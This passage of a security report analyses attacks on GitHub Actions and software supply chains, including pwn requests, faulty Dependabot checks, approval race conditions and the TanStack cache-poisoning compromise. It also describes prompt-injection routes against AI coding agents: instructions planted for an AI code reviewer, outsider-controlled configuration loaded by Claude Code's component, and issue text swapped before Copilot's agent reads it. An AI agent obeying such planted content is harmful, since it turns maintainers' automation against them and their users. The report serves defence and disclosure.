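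The account opened six pull requests over 18 hours at awesome-go, a popular list of Go software. The first four failed. In the last two, a job with the pull_request_target trigger fetched and ran the attacker's version of a quality-check script. Sharma reports that the final attempt sent a repository token with write access to an outside server. GitHub cancels such tokens when the job ends, so the attacker had only minutes to use it. Sharma writes that the repositories other than Trivy's remained intact.

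Akri, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, had a workflow that changed version numbers when someone requested it in a comment. The workflow did not check who wrote the comment. The attacker opened a pull request with an altered script and posted the comment, and the workflow ran the script. Its log records that this step succeeded, although a later step failed because it could not authenticate.

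Evidence from a Microsoft repository and a Datadog repository is less direct. Both had workflows, triggered by comments, that pasted branch names (Microsoft) or file names (Datadog) into scripts. Sharma infers from unexplained pauses in the logs that the attacker's commands ran. One step in the Microsoft workflow should have taken milliseconds but took more than two and a half minutes. The delay is consistent with a program downloading and running, but it doesn't show what the program achieved.

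Datadog disputes that the attack on it succeeded, saying its existing detection and preventive controls stopped it. Both versions could be true if some commands started but failed to steal or change anything. Datadog's engineers still treated the weakness as real. Within nine hours, they limited the workflow to members and owners, moved the outsiders' text into environment variables and made the token read-only in eight workflow files. In a separate account of the campaign, Datadog reports malicious contributions to two of its repositories, one more than Sharma lists.

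The remaining two targets were RustPython, where the account tried another malicious branch name, and ambient-code/platform, where it planted instructions that an AI code reviewer refused to follow. Of the seven targets, one was indisputably taken over, and the logs are strong evidence that the attacker's code ran at two others. Higher counts depend on how much weight one gives to a pause in a log as evidence that the code ran.

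The prt-scan campaign relied on volume, opening well over 500 pull requests, each with hostile code in a file that the project's tests or build might run. Every attempt depended on a workflow with the pull_request_target trigger fetching and running that code. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen publicly identified the campaign on 2 April 2026, but Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traced it back to 11 March, through six waves from six accounts. The first account opened ten pull requests, and the last opened more than 475 in 26 hours.

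Wiz, a cloud security company, analysed more than 450 of the attempts and found that dozens had succeeded, fewer than 10%. Most of the successful attempts hit small hobby projects and exposed only the job's short-lived token. In the confirmed exceptions, the attacker published malicious versions of two packages on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. The two packages shared a maintainer and had 106 affected versions in total. Wiz also verified the theft of some credentials for Amazon's cloud service, Cloudflare and Netlify.

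The low success rate was partly due to the attacker's mistakes. The code tried to add workflows and attach labels, which need write access that the stolen tokens usually lacked. Some pull requests contained build files for the wrong programming language. Sentry, NixOS and other large projects also blocked the attempts with defences such as requiring approval for first-time contributors, restricting who could start a workflow, or running workflows only when certain files changed.

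Wiz infers from the campaign's speed, and from code adapted to each project's tools, that the attacker used AI. It concludes that automation now lets unskilled attackers try hundreds of targets at once. The evidence for AI is circumstantial, but the conclusion about scale holds even if the attacker didn't use it. The attacker misunderstood GitHub's permissions and still compromised two published packages, because each attempt took almost no effort.

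The two campaigns cannot be ranked by their success rates. The hackerbot-claw account searched for weak workflows first and returned to some of them repeatedly, so a high share of successes among its known targets is unsurprising. Wiz's percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and most attempts were against projects that the attacker had examined only superficially.

### GitHub's new defaults

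GitHub Security Lab warned about pwn requests in 2021, but projects kept creating them. Fiedler and Larson, who work on security for the Python Software Foundation, argue that the affected maintainers were not careless, because "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one". *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* argues that in each incident a GitHub feature behaved exactly as documented. If both are right, better documentation alone would not have solved the problem. Since late 2025, GitHub has changed its defaults.

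The first change, described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), was due to take effect on 8 December 2025. Until then, an outsider could open a pull request against any branch, and GitHub would run that branch's version of the workflow. A maintainer who had fixed the workflow on the default branch might have left the vulnerable version on an old branch, where outsiders could still trigger it. GitHub now always takes the workflow from the default branch.

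The same update changed how GitHub checks the rules for environments, which are named destinations, such as a production server, with their own secrets. It used to check them against the branch the outsider proposed, and now checks them against the version of the project in which the job runs. Neither change helps if the workflow on the default branch is vulnerable. GitHub acknowledged this and advised projects to keep outsiders' code and text from influencing what such a job runs.

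The second change came on 18 June 2026, when GitHub (2026) released version 7 of the checkout step. This version blocks jobs with the pull_request_target trigger from fetching a fork's proposed code, and does the same for workflow_run jobs if a pull request started the earlier workflow. GitHub planned to add the same block on 16 July to all older versions it still supported. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* later reported that updated older versions block the same requests, which suggests that this went ahead.

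Workflows that name only a major version of the checkout step receive the update automatically, while those that name an exact version don't get it until someone upgrades them. Security advice recommends pinning components to exact versions to protect against malicious updates, but here it delays a protective one. Datadog found that 71% of organisations never pin any component to its exact code, so the automatic update probably reached many projects.

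The new checkout step leaves several other routes open. A workflow can still fetch a fork's code with its own commands or in a job started by a comment, and it can fetch code from an unrelated repository that an outsider controls. The step also doesn't prevent script injection, which requires no fetching. A project that needs the old behaviour can turn off the refusal with the allow-unsafe-pr-checkout setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

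The third change restricts the trigger itself. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) published a plan for central rules about which events may start workflows, with an "evaluate mode" that reports what a rule would block without blocking it. It then used these rules to create a default policy that blocks pull_request_target in public repositories. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed enforcement from 2 November to 2 December. It also scheduled two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, during which affected workflows would fail visibly.

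In late November GitHub's guide still described the policy as being in evaluate mode. Whether enforcement began on the scheduled day remains unconfirmed.

The policy does not apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. Nor does it replace a policy that a project has already set for itself. Within public repositories, its coverage overlaps with that of the checkout step but is not the same:

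| Weakness in a public repository | New checkout step | Trigger policy, once enforced |
|---|---|---|
| A pull_request_target job fetches fork code with the checkout step and runs it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A pull_request_target job fetches fork code with its own commands and runs it | No effect | Blocks it |
| A pull_request_target job pastes an outsider's text into a script | No effect | Blocks it |
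| A workflow_run job, following a pull request, fetches fork code with the checkout step and runs it | Blocks it | No effect |
| A comment starts a job that runs fork code or pastes the comment into a script | No effect | No effect |

The trigger policy would have stopped every prt-scan attempt on public repositories without an exception. Against hackerbot-claw, it would have protected awesome-go and Trivy, but not Akri or the Microsoft and Datadog repositories, where comments started the workflows. It would not have stopped the attack on elementary-data. GitHub has said that it may strengthen other triggers in future releases, but organisations can already block comment triggers themselves. Fiedler and Larson explain that a paid plan allows one policy for all of an organisation's repositories, while on the free plan the owner has to set it in each repository.

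### Why projects keep the trigger

Projects that depend on pull_request_target can write a policy that allows it, and can limit the exception to particular workflow files. The exception is easy to justify for jobs that label or comment, because they need write access and never have to run the outsider's code. GitHub recommends giving even these jobs a token with as few permissions as possible and only the secrets they use. By default, they also cannot save files to the default branch's shared build cache.

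Exceptions for jobs that fetch outsiders' code are harder to justify, and GitHub's explanations of the trigger conflict. GitHub Security Lab wrote that the trigger was meant for pull requests whose contents the job would not build or run. GitHub's announcement of the new checkout step says the trigger existed because some workflows need to fetch a fork's code with elevated trust. One of its examples is a report on test coverage (how much of the code the tests exercise) in a project that relies on a private package store. This example is hard to reconcile with GitHub's advice to turn off the protection only if the job never runs the code it has fetched, because measuring coverage normally involves running the tests.

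The two-workflow arrangement works when only the reporting needs privileges, but not when the outsider's code must run with access to the secret, as when the tests download private packages. In that case, a project can give the job a password that gives access only to those packages and accept that an outsider may steal it, or have a maintainer read each change before the job starts.

Other projects have decided the convenience is not worth the risk. Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, forbids many of GitHub's most dangerous triggers in its own repositories. Fiedler, at the Python Software Foundation, has set up an event policy for the organisation that maintains PyPI. In November 2026, Larson was still moving the last few repositories in the Python language's organisation away from insecure triggers so that the same policy could apply there without breaking workflows.

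## Permission checks that look only at the last actor

Projects that keep a privileged trigger often add a condition so the job runs only for people or programs they trust. The condition has to rely on information in the event that started the job, such as an account name, a label or a maintainer's approval. These can come from different parties, and perhaps none of them wrote the code or text the job uses.

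| What a workflow can check | What it establishes | What can still come from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering account | Who caused the latest event | The proposed code |
| Pull request's author | Who opened the pull request | Commits added to it later |
| Author's name on a commit | Very little, because a committer can enter any name | The entire commit |
| Label or maintainer's comment | Who attached or wrote it | Changes made afterwards |
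| Assignment of an issue to an AI agent | Who assigned it, or that a program did | The issue's text |
| Approving review | Who approved one version | Later versions |

The name on a commit (a saved set of changes) is the least reliable of these. Checkmarx's *Surprise* describes malicious commits that attackers added to hundreds of repositories in July 2023 under the name of Dependabot, a GitHub bot. The attackers got access with tokens stolen from developers and used Dependabot's name only to disguise the commits in each project's history. Dependabot took no part in this attack, but it did act in the cases below.

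### Dependabot and the outsider's pull request

Dependabot checks the outside packages a project uses and opens a pull request when a newer version appears. Approving each update by hand is tedious, so many teams have a workflow that merges the updates automatically. The workflow gets the write access it needs from pull_request_target, and a condition restricts it to Dependabot.

In *GitHub Actions exploitation*, Vincent (2024) found this condition written incorrectly in the workflows of Spring Security, a Java security framework, and tRPC, a programming library. The workflows checked the triggering account, which GitHub sets to whoever caused the most recent event. An outsider could open a pull request containing their own code, and Dependabot could then be the last account to update it. The condition would then be true, and the workflow would merge the outsider's code using a token that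 the outsider could not have obtained directly. Vincent confirmed this on a copy of Spring Security.

The fix is to check who opened the pull request, which doesn't change when somebody else updates it. A Homebrew workflow that Vincent examined already did this, as does a ready-made component that many projects use to read details of Dependabot's updates. He found no way to make Dependabot open a pull request in a project he didn't control. This doesn't prove that no such attack exists, so BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* lists the author field as "most likely" safe.

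In *Release-Drafter To google/accompanist Compromise*, Khan (2024) reported the same faulty condition in Release Drafter, a tool that prepares release notes. The workflow ran code from the pull request, so the condition was the only protection against a pwn request from an outsider. Khan used a private replica to show that the attack could have reached a Google project that used the tool.

Attackers exploited the error at Kong, a company that makes software for managing network traffic. According to Kong, its engineers switched one workflow to pull_request_target in August 2024 and put Dependabot on the list of accounts allowed to start it, so they could test the bot's updates sooner. An anonymous researcher reported the weakness in November. Kong replaced the project's secrets and corrected the workflow on every active branch, but missed some old, unused branches.

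On 23 December, an attacker opened a pull request against one of those old branches. The job exposed a personal access token that several of the project's automated processes used. About 22 hours later, the attacker used this token to start protected workflows, then published a version of Kong's software containing a cryptocurrency miner. Users downloaded it 202 times before Kong removed it. GitHub later decided to take pull_request_target workflows only from the default branch. This would have made the old branches harmless, but it would not have corrected the condition.

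BoostSecurity argues that outsiders could exploit any public app, not just Dependabot, in the same way if they can prompt it to act and projects trust what it does. In January 2026 GitHub removed several Dependabot comment commands. This closed one variation of the attack, but projects still can't safely rely on checking the triggering account. Scanners such as zizmor now flag this check, so projects can find it themselves.

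Anthropic's GitHub component for running its coding agent, Claude Code, made a broader version of the same assumption. It normally required the triggering account to have write access but accepted any account whose name ended in "[bot]". In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) points out that anyone can create an app, so the ending shows only that the account belongs to software. Only one of the component's two modes also checked for a human user. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic extended the check to both modes within four days.

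A permission check can correctly verify the account that triggers an agent without checking who wrote the content the agent uses. Tenable (2026) reported a separate flaw in the same component, in which an authorized user started the agent but the agent loaded its configuration from an outsider's pull request. Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 1.0.78.

Projects still need to know who triggered a job. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* describes an August 2026 attack on an npm package whose workflow published code when any pull request participant posted a certain comment. Checking the commenter's role would have stopped that attacker. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, a feature still in public preview, lets administrators enforce such checks centrally by listing the users, roles and apps that may start workflows. But a list that includes Dependabot would have allowed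 the event in Vincent's test. The feature's separate rules about permitted triggers are more useful against that attack.

### Why a workflow's own events usually start nothing

Another GitHub rule sometimes interrupts a chain of automated actors. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that events created with a workflow's repository token normally don't start further workflows. GitHub designed the rule for a different purpose, to prevent loops in which a workflow that runs after every code change makes a change itself and could keep restarting and run up costs.

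Two events, workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch, are exempt because their purpose is to start workflows on request. Pull requests have also been partly exempt since June 2026. When a workflow opens or updates one with the repository token, GitHub prepares the usual test runs but holds them until someone with write access approves. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that such pull requests previously got no tests, and that projects sometimes merged them untested by accident. Approval is still required because generated code could otherwise start workflows with access to sensitive information.

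The rule does not cover personal access tokens, which belong to users, or tokens issued to apps. If a workflow uses a personal token to label an issue, workflows that respond to labels will start, which they would not do if it had used the repository token. GitHub recommends personal or app tokens to projects that want one workflow to start another. The exception makes sense if the rule is meant to prevent accidental loops, since a project that has created a separate token and stored it as a secret has presumably linked its workflows on purpose.

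However, the rule is poorly suited to preventing authority laundering, because whether a chain continues depends on the type of token, regardless of where the content came from. Kong's stolen token was a personal one, so the attacker could use it to start other workflows. Apps can also receive permission to change workflow files, which GitHub never gives the repository token.

### Approval of one version, use of another

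Even a trusted maintainer's genuine approval can authorise something the maintainer never saw. The maintainer approves one version, an outsider replaces it, and the automation uses the replacement. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

GitHub's repository for Dependabot had this flaw. Maintainers could start a privileged build of an outsider's pull request after approving it. Khan's *Dependabot Core TOCTOU Writeup* describes a workflow that confirmed the approval in one job and fetched the code in another. The project had configured GitHub to cancel approvals when new code arrived, so the approval was still valid when the first job checked it. But in a December 2024 run, almost 19 seconds passed before the second job fetched the code, and any change made in that interval would have gone into the build. The workflow could publish the software images that Dependabot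 runs on, and one build had about 35,000 downloads.

GitHub fixed the flaw within two days of Khan's report in January 2025. The workflow now records the approved commit's identifier with the approval, and stops if the code it fetches has a different one. Git calculates the identifier from the commit's contents, so changing the code changes the identifier. Checking the branch name would not detect a change, because the name always refers to the latest version.

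A bot that NVIDIA used had a similar weakness. When a maintainer commented to approve an outsider's pull request for testing, the bot copied the code into a branch of NVIDIA's own repository, where GitHub treated it as trusted. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* reports that the bot confirmed the maintainer's authority and then copied whatever version was newest. The bot also had permission to add workflow files. In spring 2025, NVIDIA began requiring the maintainer's comment to include the identifier of the approved commit.

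Issues and comments have no commit identifier. BoostSecurity found that an issue's author could rewrite its text in the roughly three seconds between a maintainer assigning the issue to GitHub's Copilot agent and the agent reading it. GitHub has since fixed this. Anthropic addressed a related weakness in its component by making it ignore issues and comments edited after the triggering event.

Comparing times is less reliable for code because, as GitHub Security Lab warns, outsiders can forge the date on a commit. Jupyter Notebook, a popular tool for writing and running code, tried the better method of comparing the time of the maintainer's comment with GitHub's record of the last upload. But the script tried to read the upload time from the wrong part of GitHub's response, got no value and skipped the comparison. The researcher who had reported the original problem reviewed this fix, but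 the error went unnoticed from 2024 until BoostSecurity found it in the summer of 2025. A safer script would have stopped the job when the value was missing.

GitHub Security Lab first recommended labels only as a temporary measure, but in a later article it prefers them to comments. This advice depends on the workflow fetching the exact commit identified in the label event, so that it does not pick up later changes. Comment events do not identify a commit. The label event records the newest commit when the label is added, but that commit may be newer than the one the maintainer read. BoostSecurity therefore prefers formal reviews, which record the commit the reviewer was viewing.

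The problem also occurs in Gerrit, Google's code-review system. Reviewers vote on a proposed change, and a project's settings determine which votes carry over to a new version. Carrying votes over saves work when, for instance, the new version only corrects the description. Tenable's *GerriScary* (2025) found at least 18 Google projects, including ChromiumOS, in which votes carried over too readily and any registered user could upload a new version of someone else's change.

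An outsider could upload a new version of an approved change, and it could keep the votes given to the version it replaced. Bots merged approved changes, and in ChromiumOS they did so about five minutes after the final vote. Tenable got a harmless comment into ChromiumOS, but did not test on a live project whether an outsider could upload a new version before the bot merged the change. Google changed the settings to require a fresh review of each new version, and ChromiumOS also limited who could upload new versions.

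### Bots that approve and bots that merge

Homebrew, a widely used software installer, once relied on two bots for routine updates. According to Homebrew's *Security Incident Disclosure* (2021), one bot approved pull requests that changed only a program's version number, and its approval triggered the other bot to merge them. CNCF's *Compromise of code review and merge process* explains that the reviewing bot depended on a component that could overlook some changed lines. An outsider could therefore add code that the bot would approve without detecting it.

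The merging bot checked for an approval and found one from an authorised account. It did not examine the change itself, so it relied on the other bot having read it correctly. With Homebrew's permission, a researcher demonstrated the flaw in April 2021, and Homebrew removed both automations.

Insiders could use bot approvals to avoid review too. Many projects require an approval from a second person before anyone can merge a change. Users could meet this requirement with an approval from GitHub Actions and merge code that no other person had reviewed, so GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to prevent this. To avoid breaking existing workflows, GitHub still counted these approvals by default, and administrators had to disable them.

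### Binding the author, the version and the action

A sound check covers, in one decision, who wrote the content, which exact version it is and what the automation may do with it. For a Dependabot update, the workflow would confirm that Dependabot opened the pull request and that nobody else had added commits, then merge only the commit that passed the tests. Permission to merge would not include permission to publish, which is why Kong decided to separate its publishing credentials from its build and put a person between building and publishing.

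Tying approval to a specific commit is harder when an outsider's code needs secrets. A formal review identifies the right commit, but when a review of a fork's pull request starts a job, GitHub gives that job a read-only token and no other secrets. The project must pass the approved commit's identifier to a separate privileged job, which must verify it again before running anything.

Even a reliable check of the author can't establish whether the code an update brings in is safe. A genuine Dependabot update may change only a version number, but the new version contains code that the package's maintainers wrote.

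Stricter checks remove automation that made these workflows attractive. If every approval applies to one commit, a contributor who corrects a typing error has to wait for another approval. NVIDIA's maintainers have to copy an identifier into each comment, and Jupyter disabled its workflow until it could redesign it. Homebrew now has a human maintainer review and merge every change, including the version updates that its bots used to handle. GitHub Security Lab notes that people make mistakes when they label manually. Reviewers are likely to make more mistakes when most of the changes are routine. For small version updates, a project may reasonably keep automatic merging if it checks the pull request's author and the exact commit, and accepts the remaining risk from the package itself.

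## Shared build caches and validly signed malicious releases

Tying an approval to an exact commit protects a release only if the release is built from that commit alone. Most builds also reuse files from earlier runs, which the commit's identifier does not cover.

### How a cache connects two runs

A build cache stores files from one automated run so that later runs can reuse them. For example, a JavaScript project may depend on hundreds of outside packages, and downloading them all for every test is slow. The first run therefore saves its downloads under a label, often calculated from the operating system and the project's list of exact package versions. A later run that needs the same packages calculates the same label and restores the files.

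If one run saves altered files to a shared build cache and a later run uses them, whoever controlled the first run also influences the second. This attack is called cache poisoning. The two runs never call each other, they can be hours apart on different machines, and neither workflow file has to mention the other. The attack works because the label on the cached files describes what they should be but doesn't record who saved them or what other code was running at the time.

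The hypothetical triage bot and release job had the same arrangement, but that project's owners set up the file transfer deliberately. Maintainers may not know that a cache also transfers files. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) relays developers' comments that many organisations don't realise GitHub's caches are shared between workflows.

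GitHub limits this sharing by giving branches separate cache scopes. A job triggered by pull_request saves files outside the default branch's scope, so a release run on the default branch does not restore them. A pull_request_target job runs in the context of the default branch, and until June 2026 it could save files in that branch's scope. A release run that restored those files would still have a genuine login and an unaltered workflow file, so checking either would reveal nothing wrong.

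Khan described this kind of attack in May 2024, and the attack on Ultralytics that December used a similar method. Cline, an AI coding tool, later had a similar weakness in a shared cache. The best-documented case is the attack on TanStack, a group of open-source libraries for building web applications.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), which Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack, gives a timeline in UTC. On 10 May 2026, the attacker forked the TanStack Router repository and gave the fork an unrelated name to make it harder to find in a search for the project's forks. At about 10:49 the next morning, the attacker opened a pull request, purportedly to simplify part of the build.

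The project's main test workflow used the ordinary trigger, so GitHub held it until a maintainer approved the newcomer's code, and no maintainer did. Two other workflows used pull_request_target, which doesn't wait for that approval. One of them fetched and built the newcomer's code to measure how the change would affect package size. Building an outsider's code in a pull_request_target workflow is the fault behind every pwn request.

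The workflow's author had tried to contain the danger by running the outsider's code in a job with read-only permissions and using a separate job to post the results as a comment. But the read-only setting restricts the repository token, and GitHub saves cache files with a different, internal credential that the setting doesn't affect.

At 11:29, the size-measuring job saved a 1.1-gigabyte entry in the main branch's cache, under the label the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later, the attacker replaced the proposed change with a copy of the main branch, closed the pull request and deleted its branch. After that, the pull request showed no changed files, but the cache entry was still there.

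Exactly how the job saved the entry is somewhat uncertain. The first version of the postmortem listed this as an open question, and *TanStack Compromised* (Carta, 2026) describes a different mechanism. In both accounts, the outsider's code ran in a job that could write to the cache that the release workflow used.

Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow as usual. A minute later the maintainer merged another, which started it again. Both runs restored the poisoned files and ran the attacker's code. The workflow had permission to request a publishing credential, and the attacker's code took that credential from the run.

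The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages, two of each, in under six minutes. The first set reached npm at 19:20:39 and the second at 19:26:14.

| Actor | Rights it held | Check that was missing or too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Propose a change | None needed, since anyone may do this |
| Size-measuring job | Read the project; save to the main branch's cache | Nobody reviewed the outsider's code before the job ran it |
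| Release run | Change the project; request a publishing credential | The run did not check who had saved the files it restored |
| npm | Accept new versions and distribute them | npm confirmed which workflow the credential came from, but not which step had used it |

The attacker's own permissions never changed, and the size-measuring job couldn't publish anything either. Carta lists the job's permissions as reading the project's files, with no right to request a publishing credential. The attacker could request one only when the release run used the cached files.

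Anyone who installed an affected version ran code that collected passwords and tokens from their machine. The code then looked for other packages the victim maintained and tried to publish malicious versions of them. The SLSA project, which sets security standards for building software, counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, later traced a breach of its GitHub environment to the same attack.

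### Trusted publishing

The attacker took a credential from trusted publishing, a system intended to remove the need for the long-lived npm tokens that maintainers use to publish by hand. TanStack's report that the attacker stole no npm tokens is true of those long-lived tokens.

With trusted publishing, maintainers authorize a specific workflow in a specific repository to publish their packages to npm. When the workflow runs, it can request a short-lived token from GitHub that identifies the repository, workflow and branch. npm accepts the package if GitHub's signature on the token is valid and the token's details match the maintainers' settings. The project doesn't have to store a publishing password that a thief could find months later.

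The maintainers' instructions to npm apply to the whole workflow. TanStack's release workflow had a publishing step that was supposed to run only if the tests passed, but code running elsewhere in the workflow could also obtain the credential. The attacker's code sent its packages directly to npm without using that step. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, confirms that the attacker published through the genuine link between TanStack and npm and had not modified the workflow.

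The release job had the same kind of ambient authority as Hardy's compiler. Everything that ran in the job could publish, including the tests and the outside packages they loaded. TanStack criticises trusted publishing for having no review of individual publications. It suggests either returning to manually reviewed publishing with short-lived tokens or finding a way to detect packages that come from an unexpected step.

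A project can also put publishing in a separate job that runs no tests and installs no dependencies, and give only that job permission to request the credential. This would probably have stopped this attack, because the tests failed and the publishing job would not have started. If the tests had passed, the publishing job would have published the malicious package produced by the poisoned build.

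### Valid attestations on malicious packages

npm packages published this way can carry a provenance attestation, a signed record of which build system produced a package and from which source. To sign it, the workflow presents its identity token to Sigstore, a public signing service, which issues a certificate for that identity. The attacker had the identity token, and so could obtain valid signatures as well as publish.

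According to the SLSA project's analysis, the attestations on the malicious packages named the correct build system, repository, workflow and branch. Nobody could have distinguished them from those on TanStack's legitimate releases. The packages did come from TanStack's own release workflow, so checking their origin would not have stopped a user from installing the malware.

This kind of attestation is mainly a delegation record. It identifies the workflow that TanStack authorised to publish and the source that the run started from. It does not list the cached files that the run restored or the pull request that influenced them. Those belong in the influence record.

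An attestation also doesn't show whether the producer intended the build. SLSA describes such a case as one where "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended." The evidence was accurate about the build system and the workflow, but many users would also take an attestation to mean that the package's contents came from the named source. That was false for these packages, because each contained a file of about 2.3 megabytes that the attacker's code had added.

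### Build Level 2 and Build Level 3

Several early reports overstated the failure. Kurmi (2026), whose company, StepSecurity, detected the attack, wrote that the packages carried valid attestations for SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades build systems by how well they resist tampering, and Level 3 is meant to prevent one build from interfering with another. If Kurmi had been right, the attacker would have defeated that protection.

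SLSA replies that the signatures were valid but the build system did not meet Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 2 provenance protects users against impostors. Someone who publishes a package with a deceptively similar name cannot produce an attestation linking it to the real project's repository, because they don't control that repository's workflows.

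Level 2 doesn't require the build service to isolate builds from each other or to keep signing credentials away from the steps of a build. Level 3 adds both requirements. Under its rules:

- one build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses;
- a build must not be able to reach the build platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- one build must not be able to alter the environment of a later one.

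According to SLSA, the TanStack attack broke all three. The pull request's job poisoned the release run's cache, the release run exposed its signing identity, and the attacker's code persisted from one run to the next.

The levels also differ in whom a user has to trust. At Level 2, the build service signs the record, but anyone who can influence the build's environment can corrupt what the record describes. At Level 3, the platform must generate or verify every field itself, where the build steps can't interfere.

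Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by building with a shared workflow that someone else maintains. SLSA acknowledges that this transfers trust to whoever controls the workflow. This can still be worthwhile, because specialists can examine one shared workflow more closely than thousands of maintainers can examine their own.

Even Level 3 covers only the build. It doesn't check whether a workflow uses a dangerous trigger or has more permissions than it needs, so the outsider's code could still have run in the size-measuring job and stolen any secrets available there. It also doesn't guarantee that the source is harmless. A Level 3 system would build malicious source code as written and sign an accurate record of the build.

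### Signals during and before the attack

Both release runs failed because the attacker's code had broken the project's tests. The workflow skipped its publishing step, but new packages still appeared on npm. A publication from a failed run should be rare enough to investigate every time. Standard tools for verifying SLSA attestations don't check whether the run succeeded, and TanStack had no alert of its own.

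The first run finished at 19:20:47, eight seconds after its packages reached npm. An automatic alert at that point would have come more than five minutes before the second set of packages arrived. TanStack instead learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted a detailed report at about 19:50.

SLSA estimates that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems high, because the researcher's report came only half an hour after the first publication. (The postmortem's summary gives 20 minutes, which doesn't match its timeline.) The longer delay came afterwards, because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark most of the malicious versions as unsafe and wait for npm's security staff to remove them.

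The alert would also miss a more careful attacker. TanStack considers it lucky that the malicious code broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the workflow would have run its normal publishing step, both runs would have succeeded, and the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

There were other clues in the packages. OSV dates the last good version of most of them to 15 March, so it was unusual for two new versions to appear within minutes of each other after eight weeks without a release. The added file was also missing from each package's list of contents. Unlike the failed runs, these clues could have been seen by someone without access to TanStack's systems, but each has innocent explanations and would cause false alarms.

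Carta writes that his company's scanner identified the route from the size-measuring workflow to the release workflow on 16 April, 25 days before the attack, and alerted the company's clients. He is a vendor making this claim after the event, and his post's timeline places the pull request more than eight hours later than TanStack's does. The claim is still plausible, because both workflow files were public and anyone who read them together could have seen the weakness. A reviewer who read only the release workflow would have found an ordinary cache and no sign of who else could write to it.

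### GitHub's read-only cache rule

GitHub closed this route about six weeks after the attack. As GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, its service had previously given every workflow event a credential that could both read and write the cache. Since 26 June, a job gets a read-only credential if it meets two conditions:

1. someone who is not a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event;
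2. the job runs in the default branch's context and uses that branch's shared cache.

The rule covers pull_request_target, comments on issues, and workflow_run jobs that follow a pull request from a fork. These jobs can still restore files from the cache, but if they try to save any, the save fails with a warning and the job continues. Scheduled runs and events that normally require write access, such as a change to the main branch, keep full use of the cache. The ordinary pull_request trigger can also still save files, because it doesn't save them to the default branch's cache.

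The restriction would have stopped the TanStack attack at the point where the size-measuring job saved its files. It also corrects the mistake in that job's design by limiting the internal credential that the read-only setting did not restrict. GitHub's servers enforce it, so maintainers don't have to update anything. GitHub's other change that June, the safer checkout step, would not have reached TanStack's workflow automatically, because the workflow specified an exact version of the step.

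Projects that used these jobs to fill the cache now need a separate workflow, with a trusted trigger, to save the files. A maintainer can instead opt out by declaring a cache-mode that permits writing. An outsider's pull request can't change this setting, but GitHub warns that opting out brings back the risk of cache poisoning.

Hostile code can still enter the cache from a run that GitHub trusts. If a change to a project's main branch starts a run that installs a compromised third-party package, that run may save the package's altered files for later runs. The rule does not prevent this because it is based on who can start a job, and here a maintainer started it.

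TanStack made broader changes. According to Masiero's *After cyberattacks*, the project removed pull_request_target from its automated tests, switched off its caches and planned to let only core maintainers change workflow files. It also considered accepting pull requests by invitation only, although some contributors feared this would discourage newcomers, who often start with a small pull request and later become maintainers. Masiero says TanStack conceded that this restriction would not have helped against the attack. That is puzzling, because the attack began with an uninvited pull request.

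### Isolated builders, rebuilders and source attestations

SLSA discusses several defences that go beyond checking for a valid signature. They act at different stages, and only some would have helped at TanStack. The elementary-data attack is a useful comparison because the malicious file there was in the project's source.

| Defence | TanStack: poisoned cache | elementary-data: malicious file in the source |
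|---|---|---|
| Isolated builder (Level 3) | Keeps the pull request's files out of the release run | Builds the malicious file faithfully |
| Independent rebuilder | Produces a clean package; the published one would not match | Reproduces the malicious package if it builds from the same source |
| Source attestation, with a rule requiring review | Accepts the release, if the merged fixes met the review rule | Rejects the release, if nobody reviewed the file |

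An isolated builder is the most direct defense against cache poisoning because it prevents the malicious package from being made. SLSA recommends that build systems keep caches separate between runs, ideally under labels that depend on everything that went into the saved files. A project can get part of this protection by turning caches off for releases, which makes those builds slower. Tests run far more often than releases, so the project would still save most of the time that caching saves now.

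Independent rebuilders build a project's source on their own machines and publish the results in their own repositories. People who downloaded TanStack's packages from a rebuilder would have been safe, because the poisoned cache existed only in TanStack's pipeline, although the malicious packages would still have reached npm. If a build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives an identical package, a rebuilder can also compare its package with the published one and expose any difference.

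Many builds are not reproducible, and rebuilding takes time. The TanStack attacker published everything in under six minutes, so a rebuilder would have protected only users willing to wait for its copy.

Source attestations record how each change entered a project, including who made it and whether it passed the required review. They would not have protected TanStack's users, because the malicious code never entered the main branch. The release runs started from two genuine fixes that a maintainer had merged. Checking that the releases came from the expected build system, repository and workflow would not have helped either, because all three were correct.

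Few organisations can check every record for every package they use, especially as these packages have dependencies of their own. SLSA proposes a verification summary, in which one trusted verifier examines the records and signs a single conclusion for others to rely on. The verifier would have caught the TanStack packages only by looking beyond the attestations, for example at the failed runs or the result of a rebuild.

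## Stolen service-account tokens that open the next project

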